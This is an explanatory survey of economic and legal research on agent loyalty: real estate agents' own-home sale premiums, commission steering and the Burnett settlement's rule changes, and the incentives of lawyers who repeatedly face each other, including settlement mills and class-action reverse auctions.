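Comparing two sales of the same house controls for its location and layout, but not for work done between the sales. An agent may buy a shabby house, repaint it and sell it two years later, which is why controlling for the listing text lowers the estimated premium in the repeat sales too.

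The older word list consisted mostly of praise, so it was poor at identifying houses in bad condition. Liu and colleagues could compare 59 of its words and phrases with their own, and only 34 of those were on their Phoenix list.

Adding hundreds of words to a model might shrink any estimate by chance. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that each house had another's text. The premium returned to about its level without text, so the original descriptions seem to contain information about the houses.

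They conclude that agents do not use their information to their clients' detriment, and the abstract of the published version (Liu et al., 2020) states that the earlier premiums "dissipate". The figures support a weaker conclusion. In Phoenix, a premium of 1.7 percent remains, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.3 percent. That is $5,100 on a $300,000 house. In Atlanta, where agents owned only about 2,000 of the homes, compared with some 16,000 in Phoenix, the estimate is almost the same but much less precise. Its interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 percent, so the result is compatible with no premium or with one nearly as large as Levitt and Syverson's.

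Liu and colleagues defend the Atlanta result with simulations in which their method reliably detected premiums as small as 1.5 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the standard error of one percentage point that they report for the actual sales. With that error, a true premium of 1.5 percent would reach statistical significance less than half the time.

The Phoenix premium also grew over time, from 0.9 percent in 2000–2003 to 2.6 percent in 2010–2013 among occupied homes, even with the description text included. Property websites spread during those years and gave ordinary sellers far more information about prices, which should have reduced the premium if clients' ignorance was its main cause. Liu and colleagues point out that the websites didn't change an agent's incentive to get more for her own house. The increase could also mean that agents' homes came to differ from clients' homes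 in ways that don't appear in the descriptions.

Another test included only agents who had sold a home of their own, and only neighbourhoods where some agent had done so. This makes the comparison fairer because it no longer sets a skilled agent's own house against the houses of clients who hired someone worse. The Phoenix premium was then 1.0 percent with the text included, and still statistically significant. The Atlanta premium was 1.4 percent and not significant.

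The results for time on the market are closer to those from Texas than to those from Chicago. Agents' homes took about two days longer to sell in Phoenix and one or two days longer in Atlanta, but these differences weren't significant. The exception was Phoenix during the housing bust, when agents' homes took about ten days longer. Waiting may be most useful in a falling market, where a client who is nervous about the next offer could be easy to persuade. But the housing-bust result could also be due to chance, since it is only one of several periods.

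### Can the text remove too much?

Adjusting for the listing descriptions corrects for quality, but it could also hide some neglect of clients, because writing a good description is part of an agent's job. If agents advertised their own homes more carefully, the model would treat the better advertising as a feature of the house. Liu and colleagues give a reasonable answer. In Phoenix, descriptions of agents' homes averaged 437 characters and those of clients' homes 426, and most of the words that mattered referred to things a buyer could check, such as granite counters.

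The fresh paint is a harder problem. Suppose $2,000 of painting would raise the price of a client's house by $5,000. A loyal agent would recommend it, but an agent who wants a quick sale might not. If agents paint their own houses and don't advise clients to do the same, their neglect costs the client $3,000, yet the model attributes the whole $5,000 to the condition of the house. But the client may have heard the advice and refused to spend the money, and sales records alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

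The descriptions are also short and leave out drawbacks such as a neighbour's barking dog. The remaining 1.5 percent or so may therefore still partly reflect differences in quality that the descriptions don't record, so it is not a firm upper or lower limit on neglect.

### Newer estimates

*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* identifies sellers with a real estate licence and their relatives, and finds a similar figure. Licensed sellers got about 1.6 percent, or $3,200, more than unlicensed ones. The spouses, siblings and parents of licence holders got about the same premium although they had no licence, which fits the idea that agents give their families better service or advice than they give strangers. The gap was larger where the seller had training in valuing property and smaller where public records were informative, so knowledge of prices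 also seems to matter.

Licence holders and their relatives appeared to gain partly by choosing when to sell. Some clients could have done the same with good advice, but a family that has to move for a job in August can't wait for a better spring market, even with a loyal agent.

GowerCrowd, a podcast about property investment, summarises a study of around 200,000 sales in Dallas between 2002 and 2013. Agents sold their own homes for 1.7 percent more than their clients' homes and paid 1.7 percent less when buying for themselves. Companies bargained even better than agents.

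*Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?* reports that agents in Singapore also buy at a discount, paying 2.54 percent less for their own homes than other buyers paid for comparable ones. They did this partly by finding bargains but mostly by bargaining well. This is evidence that agents have valuable knowledge and skill, but not that they withhold either from clients, since the other buyers may have had no agent helping them.

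Skill is a less convincing explanation on the selling side, because clients' homes have professional agents too. But some of the premium may come from clients' own choices. A client can reject her agent's advice on the asking price or accept an offer that the agent thinks is too low, whereas an agent selling her own home makes all the decisions.

Clients may also want different things from a sale than agents do. In *Who Is "Misleading" Whom in Real Estate Transactions?*, Xie (2018) used listings from Indiana and found that the gap was mainly between agents' homes and homes owned by institutions. These institutions were willing to take less for a faster sale, so a loyal agent might sell their homes quickly at a lower price. Xie also found that agents with little or moderate experience accounted for most of the gap. Inexperienced agents may be less skilled or have less of a reputation to protect.

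Levitt and Syverson did not separate vacant homes, whose owners are often in a hurry, from occupied ones. Before Liu and colleagues added the text, they found that vacant homes sold for 12 percent less than occupied ones in Atlanta and about 5 percent less in Phoenix. If clients' homes are vacant more often than agents' homes, leaving out vacancy would inflate the premium.

### Selling without a broker

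Comparing agents' homes with clients' homes shows how far an agent's service to a client may fall short of what she does for herself, but not whether the client would have been better off without an agent. A client could lose 2 percent of the price to the agent's neglect and still come out ahead if the agent's knowledge added 5 percent.

Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, compared sales through brokers in Madison, Wisconsin, with sales through FSBOMadison.com, a website where owners advertised their own homes. They found no good evidence that listing with a broker brought a higher price, though it did bring a faster sale. In the version published in 2009, they also reported that homes on the website were less likely to sell at all. The prices are before commission, so an owner who sold at the same price without a broker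 could keep some or all of the fee.

Sellers in Madison chose how to sell, which may have affected the comparison. Patient owners and good negotiators have more reason to try the website, and they would tend to get good prices anyway. An anxious first-time seller who copied them might do worse. If so, the comparison makes brokers look less useful than they would be to the average client. The Madison data cover seven years and include people who sold more than once, so Hendel and colleagues could adjust for lasting differences between households and between homes. But the same person may be relaxed about one sale and desperate to finish the next. The price comparison also includes only homes that sold, so it leaves out owners who tried the website and failed.

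Nevo seems to regard the choice as a matter of taste. He told Mims (*The Superfluousness of Realtors*, 2010) that people want different things and that the website was good because it gave them more variety.

The brokers in Madison also gave sellers a place in the multiple listing service, where most buyers look. The benefit of that exposure might have cancelled out a loss from poor advice. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) makes this point and studies a market that avoids the problem. About 800 houses and condominiums stand on land that Stanford University owns, and only faculty and some senior staff may buy them. The university's housing office lists the homes free of charge, with or without a broker, so a seller who hires a broker there pays only for the broker's own services.

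Bernheim and Meer analysed 755 home sales between January 1980 and January 2008, of which 133 involved a seller's broker. In a simple comparison, homes with brokers sold for more, but the difference almost vanished once the economists adjusted for size, age and other recorded features. When they compared sales of the same home with and without a broker, using a broker lowered the price by 5.9 to 7.7 percent.

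Selection explains the reversal. Larger and better homes were more likely to sell through brokers, perhaps because brokers pursued the listings that would earn them the most. This biased the simple comparison in brokers' favor, whereas in Madison one would suspect a bias against them.

Comparing sales of the same home does not eliminate selection entirely. An owner might hire a broker when the house needs work, or when a quick sale matters more than the price, and either would make the broker look worse. Bernheim and Meer also examined people who sold more than once and found no sign that sellers' lasting preferences or negotiating skills explained the lower prices. They had weaker evidence that brokers lowered the initial asking price and sped up the sale.

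The lower price and the commission together cost the average seller nearly $100,000. Bernheim and Meer doubt that sellers would knowingly pay so much for speed and convenience. In late 2006 they gave an early version of the paper to the housing office, and it circulated among homeowners. The share of sellers using brokers then fell from 59.5 percent that year to 28.6 percent in 2007. This suggests that many sellers had not known how little they were getting for what they paid, although one year's figures from a small market could change for other reasons.

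The Stanford estimate is larger than the Chicago premium, which is surprising because the Stanford figure is the broker's net effect, after any benefit from the broker's expertise. That expertise may add little in a closed market where every buyer reads the same circular. This would make the net effect worse than elsewhere, but would not by itself explain a loss of 6 or 7 percent. The estimate is based on 133 brokered sales, so its exact size is uncertain, and Bernheim and Meer advise against applying their figures to other markets. Still, their result makes it harder to believe that agents never cost their clients money.

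### How much is neglect, and why it isn't collusion

Levitt and Syverson's 3.7 percent is probably too high as an estimate of neglect. In Liu and colleagues' data, replacing the old word list with the new one cut the premium from 3.2 to 1.7 percent in Phoenix and from 2.0 to 1.5 percent in Atlanta. If the Chicago premium shrank in the same proportions, it would be between 2.0 and 2.8 percent. The newer estimates from other data are around 1.6 or 1.7 percent.

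Some of the remaining price gap probably reflects unrecorded quality, and some reflects clients who were in a hurry or ignored good advice. But the estimates that adjust for the listing text may understate the effect of neglect, because they may leave out improvements that a loyal agent would have recommended. One-sided neglect could plausibly account for 1 or 2 percent of the price in a typical American sale, though none of these studies rules out a figure close to zero. On a $300,000 house, 1 percent is $3,000 to the seller, before commission.

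Studies of the agent-owned premium can't distinguish neglect from a favour between agents, because they don't compare sales by how well the two agents know each other. Suppose better data confirmed that the seller had lost $3,000. The seller's agent might have recommended the first decent offer because she wanted to be finished, and the buyer's agent might have done nothing wrong and simply delivered it. The loss would be the same if the two agents had worked together for years and the buyer's agent had asked the seller's agent, as a favour, not to press for more.

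In some sales, known as dual agency, one agent represents both the buyer and the seller. If cooperation between the two sides' representatives usually harmed sellers, sellers should do worse in these sales, because no second agent has to agree to cooperate. *Dual Agent Distortions in Real Estate Transactions* (Johnson, Lin and Xie, 2015) found that dual agency made no difference to the price on average, but that the effect varied widely by owner. Dual agency was associated with prices 6.35 percent higher when an agent owned the home, 5.14 percent lower when a bank owned it and 25.10 percent lower when the government did.

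Buyers seem to do badly when their own adviser has a personal or professional tie to the seller, and distant institutional owners seem to do badly when nobody else is looking after their interests. The condition of the homes may explain some of this, especially the very large discount on government property. Even if disloyalty explains the rest, it involves one agent with two clients and doesn't require a second agent to cooperate.

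## Commissions and the steering of home buyers

American home sellers have traditionally paid the buyer's agent as well as their own. The seller agrees to a total commission, often 5 or 6 percent of the price, and the seller's agent offers part of it, typically half, to any agent who brings a buyer. For decades the multiple listing service showed this offer to agents but not to buyers.

The commission a seller offers gives the buyer's agent a reason to prefer some houses to others. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) cites an industry survey in which the median agent kept 60 percent of each commission and passed the rest to the brokerage. Suppose two $500,000 houses would suit a buyer equally well, but the first seller offers the buyer's agent 2.5 percent and the second offers 2 percent. With that split, the agent would keep $7,500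 from the first sale and $6,000 from the second. The agent may therefore be tempted to leave the second house off the list of viewings, a practice known as steering.

Agents on opposite sides of a sale also share an interest in high fees. Many represent sellers in some deals and buyers in others, so an agent who offers the buyer's agent 2.5 percent this month may be offered the same rate next month.

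The industry once set these fees openly. In 1913 the predecessor of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main trade association, adopted a code of ethics that required members to charge their local board's rate and to share it equally with an agent who found a buyer. NAR banned fee schedules in 1971 after a series of antitrust cases. But according to a 1983 Federal Trade Commission report cited in *Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025), rates stayed at about the level where the boards had last fixed them. NAR continued to require sellers to offer the buyer's agent a commission on every listing, though it could be as little as $1. In most of the markets Barry and colleagues studied, more than 99 percent of sellers offered at least 2 percent.

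### What happens to low-fee listings

Barwick and colleagues obtained the commissions offered to buyers' agents on 653,475 listings in and around Boston between 1998 and 2011. About 59 percent of sellers offered 2.5 percent, and another 31 percent offered 2 percent. The economists counted any offer below 2.5 percent as low and compared how homes with low and higher offers fared.

Low-fee homes were 5 percentage points less likely to sell, a substantial difference given that only 56 percent of the listings in this comparison sold. The low-fee homes that did sell took about eight days (12 percent) longer and fetched about the same price as the others.

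Barwick and colleagues tested whether low-fee homes sold badly because they were worse homes. They compared results for the same property across listings, when its seller offered a high fee and when its seller offered a low one. They also adjusted for words in the descriptions that indicated renovation or disrepair. Low-fee listings still did worse.

Another possible explanation is that patient sellers might ask a high price, offer a low fee, and withdraw the home if nobody meets the price. When the economists adjusted for how far the asking price exceeded the price they predicted, the gap in the chance of a sale shrank from 9 to 6 percentage points, so patience seems to explain part of the difference. But when they compared listings by the same seller, in a smaller sample, low-fee homes were still 7 points less likely to sell.

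The seller's own agent might also have made less effort, because a low total commission usually means less money for both agents. Barwick and colleagues therefore compared homes of the same type that the same agent listed in the same year for about the same total pay. For example, a $500,000 home at 2 percent and a $400,000 home at 2.5 percent would each bring the agent's brokerage $10,000. The low-fee homes were again 5 percentage points less likely to sell. This test assumes that the two sides usually split the commission equally, as they did in about 90 percent of a small sample of settlement statements.

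Steering fits the remaining pattern better than these alternatives. Homes whose sellers offered exactly 2.5 percent did worse than those with higher fees, and homes with lower fees did worse still. A low fee also did more harm where more neighbours offered a high one, as we would expect if agents can easily take buyers to a nearby house with a higher fee. Sellers did not choose their fees at random, so some hidden difference between sellers or their homes could explain these results, but only if it followed the same pattern.

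A patient seller who offered a low fee might well have come out ahead. On an average $479,000 home, cutting the total commission by one percentage point saved $4,790. Low-fee homes took about 20 days longer to sell, counting from when they were first listed. At the 5.3 percent annual cost of ownership that Barwick and colleagues use, that delay cost about $1,400. But a seller who needed the money for their next home had good reason to fear a long wait or no sale, and such fears would help keep fees high.

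### The national evidence

Trade groups object that steering makes little sense now that buyers can search for homes themselves. They add that agents have a legal duty to their clients and depend on them for referrals. The Boston data end in 2011, when far fewer people used property websites, so they cannot show whether online search has reduced steering.

Barry and colleagues examined about 264,000 listings from more than 30 large markets in 2021 and 2022. They reasoned that buyers often open a listing because an agent forwarded it, so steering should reduce views of low-fee homes on the property website Redfin. According to *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, a summary by Texas McCombs, Hatfield's business school, homes in the lowest fee group got 8 percent fewer views than those in the highest, and the groups in between got 4 percent fewer. Homes that offered less than 2 percent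 took 33 percent longer to sell than homes at the going rate, and in a typical market their risk of not selling was 75 percent greater.

These figures came from a period when most buyers had easy access to listings, so online search apparently did not remove the disadvantage of a low fee. Referrals do not fully protect buyers either, because buyers cannot complain about houses they never heard of. Still, the estimates for the lowest group may be too high. In most markets, fewer than 1 percent of sellers offered a fee below 2 percent, and sellers who depart so far from custom may be unusual in ways the data do not record. The delay is also much larger than the drop in page views, which may mean that agents discourage buyers at later stages too, or that something besides steering slows these sales.

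### Punishment by refusing to deal

Steering can explain why a seller offers the going rate, but not why brokers don't compete by charging less overall. A new broker needs only a licence and could try to win clients with low prices. *Collusion in Brokered Markets* (Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery, 2019) shows how a large number of brokers could prevent such price-cutting.

In their model, brokers announce their fees, clients choose brokers, and the brokers then decide which rivals to work with. Each buyer wants one particular house, so a sale can go ahead only if the buyer and seller share a broker or their brokers cooperate. If a broker cuts fees, all the others refuse to work with that broker, who can then arrange sales only between their own clients.

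Suppose a sale is worth $30,000 to a seller, who pays a $20,000 fee and is left with $10,000. A price-cutter represents a fifth of all buyers, so the seller has only a one-in-five chance that the right buyer is among them. Even free service would then be worth only $6,000 on average, which is less than the seller gets from an ordinary broker. The most that the price-cutter could charge is

value of a sale − (value of a sale − usual fee) ÷ share of buyers

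which in this case is $30,000 − $10,000 ÷ 0.2, or −$20,000. The broker would have to pay the seller $20,000 to take the listing.

The other brokers also need a reason to refuse to work with the price-cutter, because each refusal may lose them a commission. In the model, if anyone does, all the brokers expect a price war that wipes out their profits. If they all refuse, fees fall somewhat but stay profitable. A broker who cares enough about future business will therefore refuse.

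As in the repeated game between two lawyers, this depends on δ, the weight a broker puts on the next period. A δ of one half is enough for any number of brokers. With more brokers, each has less to gain from future high fees but also gives up fewer sales by refusing to deal with the price-cutter, so the balance stays the same.

The threat of a price war is much less effective in a crowded market. If δ is 0.9 and no broker can serve more than a fifth of buyers or sellers, that threat stops working once there are more than about 50 equal brokers. With refusals to deal, 250 equal brokers could still take the entire gain from every sale, and even an unlimited number could take 80 percent of it. Barry, Hatfield and colleagues conclude in *Not from Concentrate* (2023) that having more, smaller firms need not prevent collusion in industries where rivals have to work together.

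The model shows that collusion is possible, but it doesn't show that American brokers collude. It also has an equilibrium in which competition eliminates profits. It assumes that every broker can see the others' fees and whom they deal with. If many houses would suit each buyer, as may happen in a large development, exclusion does less harm and brokers find it harder to keep fees high.

Other agents' treatment of Redfin in its early years somewhat resembles the punishment in the model. Redfin, also a brokerage, promised to rebate two-thirds of the usual 3 percent commission to its buyers. Barry and colleagues describe sellers' agents who would not show homes to Redfin's clients or pass on their offers. This is hard to explain as steering towards a higher fee, because the rebate came out of Redfin's share. Working with these buyers would not have reduced the sellers' agents' pay, and turning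 them away put a commission at risk. In 2006 Redfin's chief executive told Congress that 63 percent of its customers reported meddling by other agents, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

In the Boston data, homes did worse if their brokerage had listed many low-fee homes in the previous three years, even after Barwick and colleagues adjusted for the fee on the current listing. Other agents may have been retaliating against those brokerages, or the brokerages may have been less effective in ways that the data don't capture.

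The model's prediction about rebates has less support. Some states ban rebates, in which an agent gives the buyer part of the commission. The model implies that these bans should help brokers keep fees high, because a price-cutting broker may have to pay buyers to attract them. But *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve note (Banerjee and Paciorek 2025), found no significant effect of the bans on the commission rates that sellers advertised. The note had no data on rebates, so buyers in states without a ban may still have paid less after rebates.

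### The Burnett verdict and the new rules

Home sellers in Missouri sued NAR and several large brokerages, arguing that the rule requiring an offer of payment to the buyer's agent was part of a conspiracy to inflate commissions. In October 2023 the jury in Burnett v. National Association of Realtors ordered NAR, HomeServices of America and Keller Williams to pay $1.78 billion, which could have been tripled under antitrust law. NAR agreed in March 2024 to pay $418 million to settle this and similar cases, and HomeServices agreed to pay $250 million.

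NAR also changed its rules from 17 August 2024. Sellers' agents can no longer use a multiple listing service to advertise an offer of pay to buyers' agents, and sellers no longer have to make such an offer. Buyers must sign an agreement with their agent that sets out the agent's pay. Sellers may still pay the buyer's agent, and Barry and colleagues note that agents can generally still find out what a seller is offering.

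A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026. Stempel (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds big real estate settlement despite class members' objections* that the judges expected the new practices to benefit the whole class of buyers and sellers. A lawyer for some objectors complained that "everyone got next to nothing" and said they might appeal to the Supreme Court.

### Have commissions fallen?

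Banerjee and Paciorek provide the best long-run figures, based on more than 45 million listings. The average commission offered to the buyer's agent fell from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent in 2023. Rising house prices could account for more than half of that decline, perhaps because agents accept a lower rate when each sale is worth more.

Their data end before the settlement, but some states already required one of its reforms, written agreements between buyers and their agents. These laws had no detectable effect on commissions, and the estimate is precise enough to make a reduction of much more than a tenth of a percentage point unlikely. However, those agreements coexisted with the old offers in the listing service, so we can't infer from this result what happens when both rules change together.

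Evidence from after August 2024 comes mostly from surveys and the industry's own records. *Post-Settlement, Buyer Agent Commissions Remain Unchanged* (2024) used data from large brokerages that handled about 17 percent of the market. The Real Deal (2025) lists several other datasets, in which commissions were flat or down by about 2 percent. A 2 percent drop would lower a commission rate from 2.5 percent of the house price to 2.45 percent, saving $200 on a $400,000 home.

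One conflicting result comes from research by the trade publisher RISMedia, cited in Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025), in which the average total commission fell from 5.64 to 4.96 percent in the months after the change. But a year after the new rules began, Real Estate News' *After a year of NAR's new rules, commissions are … up?* (2025) reported that buyers' agents were earning slightly higher rates than before.

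The Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026) also found fees relatively unchanged, according to Real Estate News (2026). The finding comes from a survey of 223 housing counsellors in 37 states in the summer of 2025. Counsellors advise many first-time buyers, so their clients may not be typical, but counsellors have less stake in the answer than brokerages do.

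The new rules, then, probably had little effect on commissions in their first year. This does not prove that the old rules had no effect. Fees also survived the end of the official schedules in 1971, and a seller who expects buyers' agents to avoid low-paying homes still has a reason to offer the usual amount. In a RISMedia survey, the share of agents who said that the seller always paid the buyer's agent fell from 86 to 71 percent just after the settlement, then rose to 78 percent.

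Agents may also have continued steering buyers by asking about commissions over the phone instead of checking the listing service. The head of the brokerage eXp Realty wrote in RISMedia that some buyers' agents had booked viewings, called to ask what the seller would pay them, and then cancelled. These are anecdotes, but they show how agents could continue the practice without a published offer.

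### A rule that loyal agents follow too

Brokers can keep this practice going just by all following the same rule, without bargaining over any particular client. A buyer's agent can skip a house that offers a low commission without speaking to the seller's agent, and the two may never deal with each other again. As a result, the seller may pay a higher commission or wait longer to sell, and the buyer may miss the most suitable house.

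Even a perfectly loyal agent might advise a seller to offer buyers' agents the going rate, because low-fee homes sell more slowly. The advice may be good for that seller, but it also helps to preserve the going rate. Comparing the result with what a loyal agent would have achieved in the same sale would therefore show no harm from the advice. The loss is visible only in comparison with the same sale in a market where buyers' agents do not steer.

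Comparing agents who know each other with agents who don't would probably also miss steering, since agents can avoid low-commission homes no matter who lists them. Barwick and colleagues could detect it because about a third of the sellers in their data offered less than the usual 2.5 percent. If every seller had offered the same rate, there would have been no low-commission homes to compare with the rest.

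## Civil lawyers who settle with each other repeatedly

Court records name the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit, so researchers can check whether cases end differently when the two lawyers know each other. The studies of house sales did not make this kind of comparison. Court records contain much less about what each client received, especially when a case settles.

### Opponents who meet again in court

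Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, studied about 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court district that includes Philadelphia. They took the cases from an existing database and added the names of the lawyers and their firms so they could identify opposing lawyers who faced each other repeatedly within the sample. Opposing lawyers met often, though few pairs of opposing clients did.

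Cases between these familiar pairs ended sooner and were more likely to settle. Johnston and Waldfogel adjusted for each lawyer's usual speed, so the result is not simply due to lawyers who close every case quickly. The sample probably understates how many lawyers knew each other, because it would count two lawyers who had met only in earlier years or in state courts as strangers. This would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

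The finding counts against the idea that lawyers who know each other mostly use the relationship to prolong cases and run up fees. If they did, familiar pairs should have taken longer. It fits Gilson and Mnookin's argument that lawyers with reputations to protect can trust each other and save their clients money. But it fits just as well with lawyers going easy on each other, because they would also finish early.

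Suppose a client pays her lawyer by the hour. Against an unfamiliar opposing lawyer, her lawyer would settle her claim for $60,000 after fourteen months and charge $12,000, leaving her $48,000. Against a familiar one, her lawyer settles after five months and charges $4,000. She then keeps $51,000 if the settlement is $55,000, but $41,000 if it is $45,000, so she could end up $3,000 better off or $7,000 worse off. Most settlement amounts are private, and a researcher who knows only that the case settled and how long it lasted can't tell whether she gained or lost.

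The cases may also differ. A lawyer might face the same few opponents in routine insurance disputes and strangers in unusual ones, and routine disputes tend to settle faster whoever handles them. Adjusting for the lawyer's usual speed would not remove that difference. Settlement amounts from cases where a lawyer fell ill and a stranger to the opposing lawyer took over would be much more informative.

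For ordinary lawsuits, nobody has shown that lawyers who repeatedly face each other settle against their clients' interests. The Philadelphia result is mildly reassuring, since most clients would rather finish sooner, but some may have given up too much to settle quickly.

### The client's right to refuse

A client in an ordinary lawsuit can turn down a settlement. *The Settlement Problem* explains that ethics rules require lawyers to follow the client's instructions, whether the client rejects an offer the lawyer considers the best available or wants to settle when the lawyer would rather fight on.

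This right protects a client who can recognise a bad offer. But most clients learn what their case is worth from the lawyer recommending the settlement, so a lawyer who wants to end the case can usually get consent by being pessimistic about the alternatives.

A client who regrets the settlement can sue for malpractice, but *Settlement Malpractice* argues that lawyers face almost no risk of liability for how they settle cases. Courts defer to lawyers' strategic judgements and usually measure harm by asking whether the client would have won the original case. That test suits someone like Todd Wilson, who argued that he would have recovered more at trial. It is little use to a client who would never have gone to trial but could have got $60,000 instead of $50,000 from a more persistent negotiator.

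### How a settlement mill prices an injury

Settlement mills became possible when the Supreme Court struck down bans on lawyers' advertising in 1977. Engstrom cites figures from a Louisiana firm that signed up 2,107 of its 2,204 callers in 2000. In a study by Herbert Kritzer, lawyers who received at least 1,000 calls a year accepted only 10 to 15 percent.

While the client gets treatment, the firm collects the bills. A negotiator, who may not be a lawyer, then sends the insurer a demand. At James Rogers's firm, the demand was often five times the client's out-of-pocket expenses. Two former employees estimated that a typical case took four or five hours of staff time. A lawyer who had worked for Joe Weiss recalled that the office had no law library and a lawyer's desk held a pen, a notepad and an adding machine.

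The negotiator and the adjuster then agree on a price. In most theories of settlement, both sides start from what a jury would probably award. Engstrom, in *Run-of-the-Mill Justice*, found that settlement mills start from past settlements instead. When she asked a South Carolina lawyer how his firm valued its cases, he answered, "What I've settled 'em for before." The prices depend more on the injury than on who caused the accident. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell regards the consistency of these prices as an advantage, and attributes it to the firms' cosy relationships with adjusters.

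Negotiators have few options if the adjuster won't pay the usual price. Weiss's firm passed such cases to outside lawyers, but Weiss testified that it settled 99 percent of the time. Rogers testified in 2000 that nobody at his firm had tried a case in at least five years, although two former employees remembered some trials.

The firm takes a percentage of the settlement. Engstrom found that this percentage is at least as high as what conventional lawyers charge, though the firm does less work and takes less risk. In the Wilson ruling, which the court later withdrew, the judge found that Rogers's firm sometimes filed a lawsuit after reaching a settlement, because filing raised its fee to 40 percent. This took more of the client's money without any involvement from the insurer's adjuster.

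### Who gains from a standard price

A going rate of twice the medical bills plus lost wages would treat three imaginary claimants very differently. The first two each have a sprained neck, $2,000 in bills and $500 in lost wages, and a trial would cost each of them $4,000. The first has a 90 percent chance of winning $5,000 at trial, but the second has only a 30 percent chance of winning the same amount because it is unclear who caused the accident. The third has a crushed leg, $40,000 in bills, $20,000 in lost wages, and a 90 percent chance of winning $400,000 at a trial that would cost $40,000.

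| Claimant | Going rate | Average result of a trial, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sprained neck, clear fault | $4,500 | $500 |
| Sprained neck, doubtful fault | $4,500 | −$2,500 |
| Crushed leg, clear fault | $100,000 | $320,000 |

The claimants with sprains do well, and the one with the weaker case gains most. The insurer may be content to pay both, since fighting would cost it money too. The claimant with the crushed leg does terribly. A loyal lawyer might also settle that case, but for much closer to $320,000.

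People with serious injuries are a minority of these firms' clients. A former negotiator at Rogers's firm estimated that 10 percent of its cases involved a fracture or a permanent injury. A San Diego lawyer, Sam Spital, testified that about 5 percent of his cases were worth more than $30,000, even though his firm sought out large claims. A survey of all clients might therefore find most of them satisfied, even if the few with large claims had lost a great deal.

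Insurers and their policyholders can lose as well. A firm that accepts nearly every caller will take on some clients who exaggerate their injuries. Engstrom also reports that settlement mills often have close ties to doctors and chiropractors, who earn more when patients have more treatment. Extra treatment raises the medical bills that the going rate depends on. The insurer pays for this even if its adjuster is loyal, since the adjuster may be unable to tell a real sprain from a false one.

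Loyal adjusters may also make low offers on serious injuries because they know these firms avoid trial. According to a former manager at Allstate, the insurer kept a log of which claimants' lawyers were aggressive and which gave in. The client with the crushed leg suffers from the firm's reputation even if the negotiator and the adjuster have never spoken before.

Repeat players probably do settle against the interests of settlement mills' badly injured clients, but most of the harm seems to come from neglect by the mills alone. Familiarity between negotiators and adjusters helps keep the going rates stable. Engstrom's interviews were not designed to test whether it also lowers payments on large claims. That would require comparing what the same negotiator gets from familiar and unfamiliar adjusters for similar injuries.

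The right to refuse a settlement is weak protection, because many clients don't know what kind of firm they have hired. Spital promised in advertisements to treat each client as if there were no others. A former lawyer at another mill told Engstrom that everyone except the client saw the work as formulaic. Engstrom proposes that courts require contingency-fee lawyers to file a public statement after each injury case, so that people could look up figures such as a firm's median recovery. These figures could mislead, because a firm that accepts only catastrophic injuries will have a high median even if it bargains badly. But an accident victim could learn that a firm that advertises itself as a fighter settles nearly every case for a few thousand dollars.

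### Class actions and the reverse auction

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Most class members never speak to the lawyers, and a settlement can bind any who do not opt out. The class lawyer therefore has far more freedom than a lawyer with one client to settle the claims for less than they are worth.

A defendant can exploit this if several lawyers have filed overlapping class actions. Suppose the claims are worth $100 million. One lawyer is holding out for $80 million, which would bring a 20 percent fee of $16 million. The defendant turns to a second lawyer, who has sued over the same product in another court and would accept $50 million, for a fee of $10 million. If a judge approves that settlement, the first lawyer loses nearly all the claims and gets no fee. The first lawyer may therefore prefer to settle for $45 million and collect $9 million,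 and the second may then go lower still. Legal scholars call this a reverse auction, because the sellers compete by cutting the price.

Reverse auctions don't depend on repeated dealing. The defendant's lawyer is serving the defendant well, and the class lawyers are competing with each other. Even a lawyer who cares about the class may accept a poor settlement, because the class could otherwise get a worse one from another lawyer. Familiarity could still make the problem worse, because a defence lawyer who has dealt with many class lawyers will know which ones accept low settlements.

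The defendant can also offer a class lawyer a generous fee in return for a low settlement. In 1995, the law professor John Coffee warned that collusion between defendants and favoured class lawyers was more likely because the same lawyers kept returning, a single court was eager for an overall settlement, and future claimants were passive (quoted in Burch and Williams, 2017, *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*).

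Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure addresses these dangers by requiring a judge to approve any class settlement. The judge must find it fair, reasonable and adequate, after considering how well the lawyers represented the class, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, what class members will receive and what the lawyers will earn. The parties must disclose any side agreement connected with the settlement. Class members can object to the settlement.

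Objectors matter because the lawyers on both sides will defend the settlement they reached, and the judge may otherwise hear only from them. Burch and Williams describe how objectors affected a settlement over hip implants made by Sulzer. The company had hired a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer, Dickie Scruggs, to design a deal that few people would leave. The deal gave class members who stayed in it a claim on nearly all of Sulzer's assets, so anyone who opted out would have had to wait at least six years to be paid. After objectors appealed, the designers increased the benefits and removed the claim on Sulzer's assets before the appeals court ruled.

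The same kind of review could catch a reverse auction, though Sulzer's settlement was not one. A judge who compares the settlement price with a serious estimate of the claims' value has some chance of noticing that the price is too low. But the judge can't see what rival lawyers would have accepted or how hard each would have fought, which also makes it hard to find out how often reverse auctions happen.

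### Lead lawyers in multidistrict litigation

Lawyers now settle many mass injury claims without a class action. In multidistrict litigation, a panel of judges sends similar federal lawsuits from around the country to one judge, who manages them until they are ready for trial. The cases are then supposed to return to the courts they came from, but Burch and Williams report that the panel has sent back only 2.9 percent. Multidistrict cases grew from 16 percent of the federal civil caseload in 2002 to 36 percent in 2014.

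Each plaintiff still has a separate lawsuit and usually their own lawyer, but the judge chooses a few lead lawyers to manage the litigation and negotiate with the defendant. These lead lawyers earn a share of what their own clients recover, plus a common-benefit fee, a percentage of other plaintiffs' settlements, for work that helped everyone.

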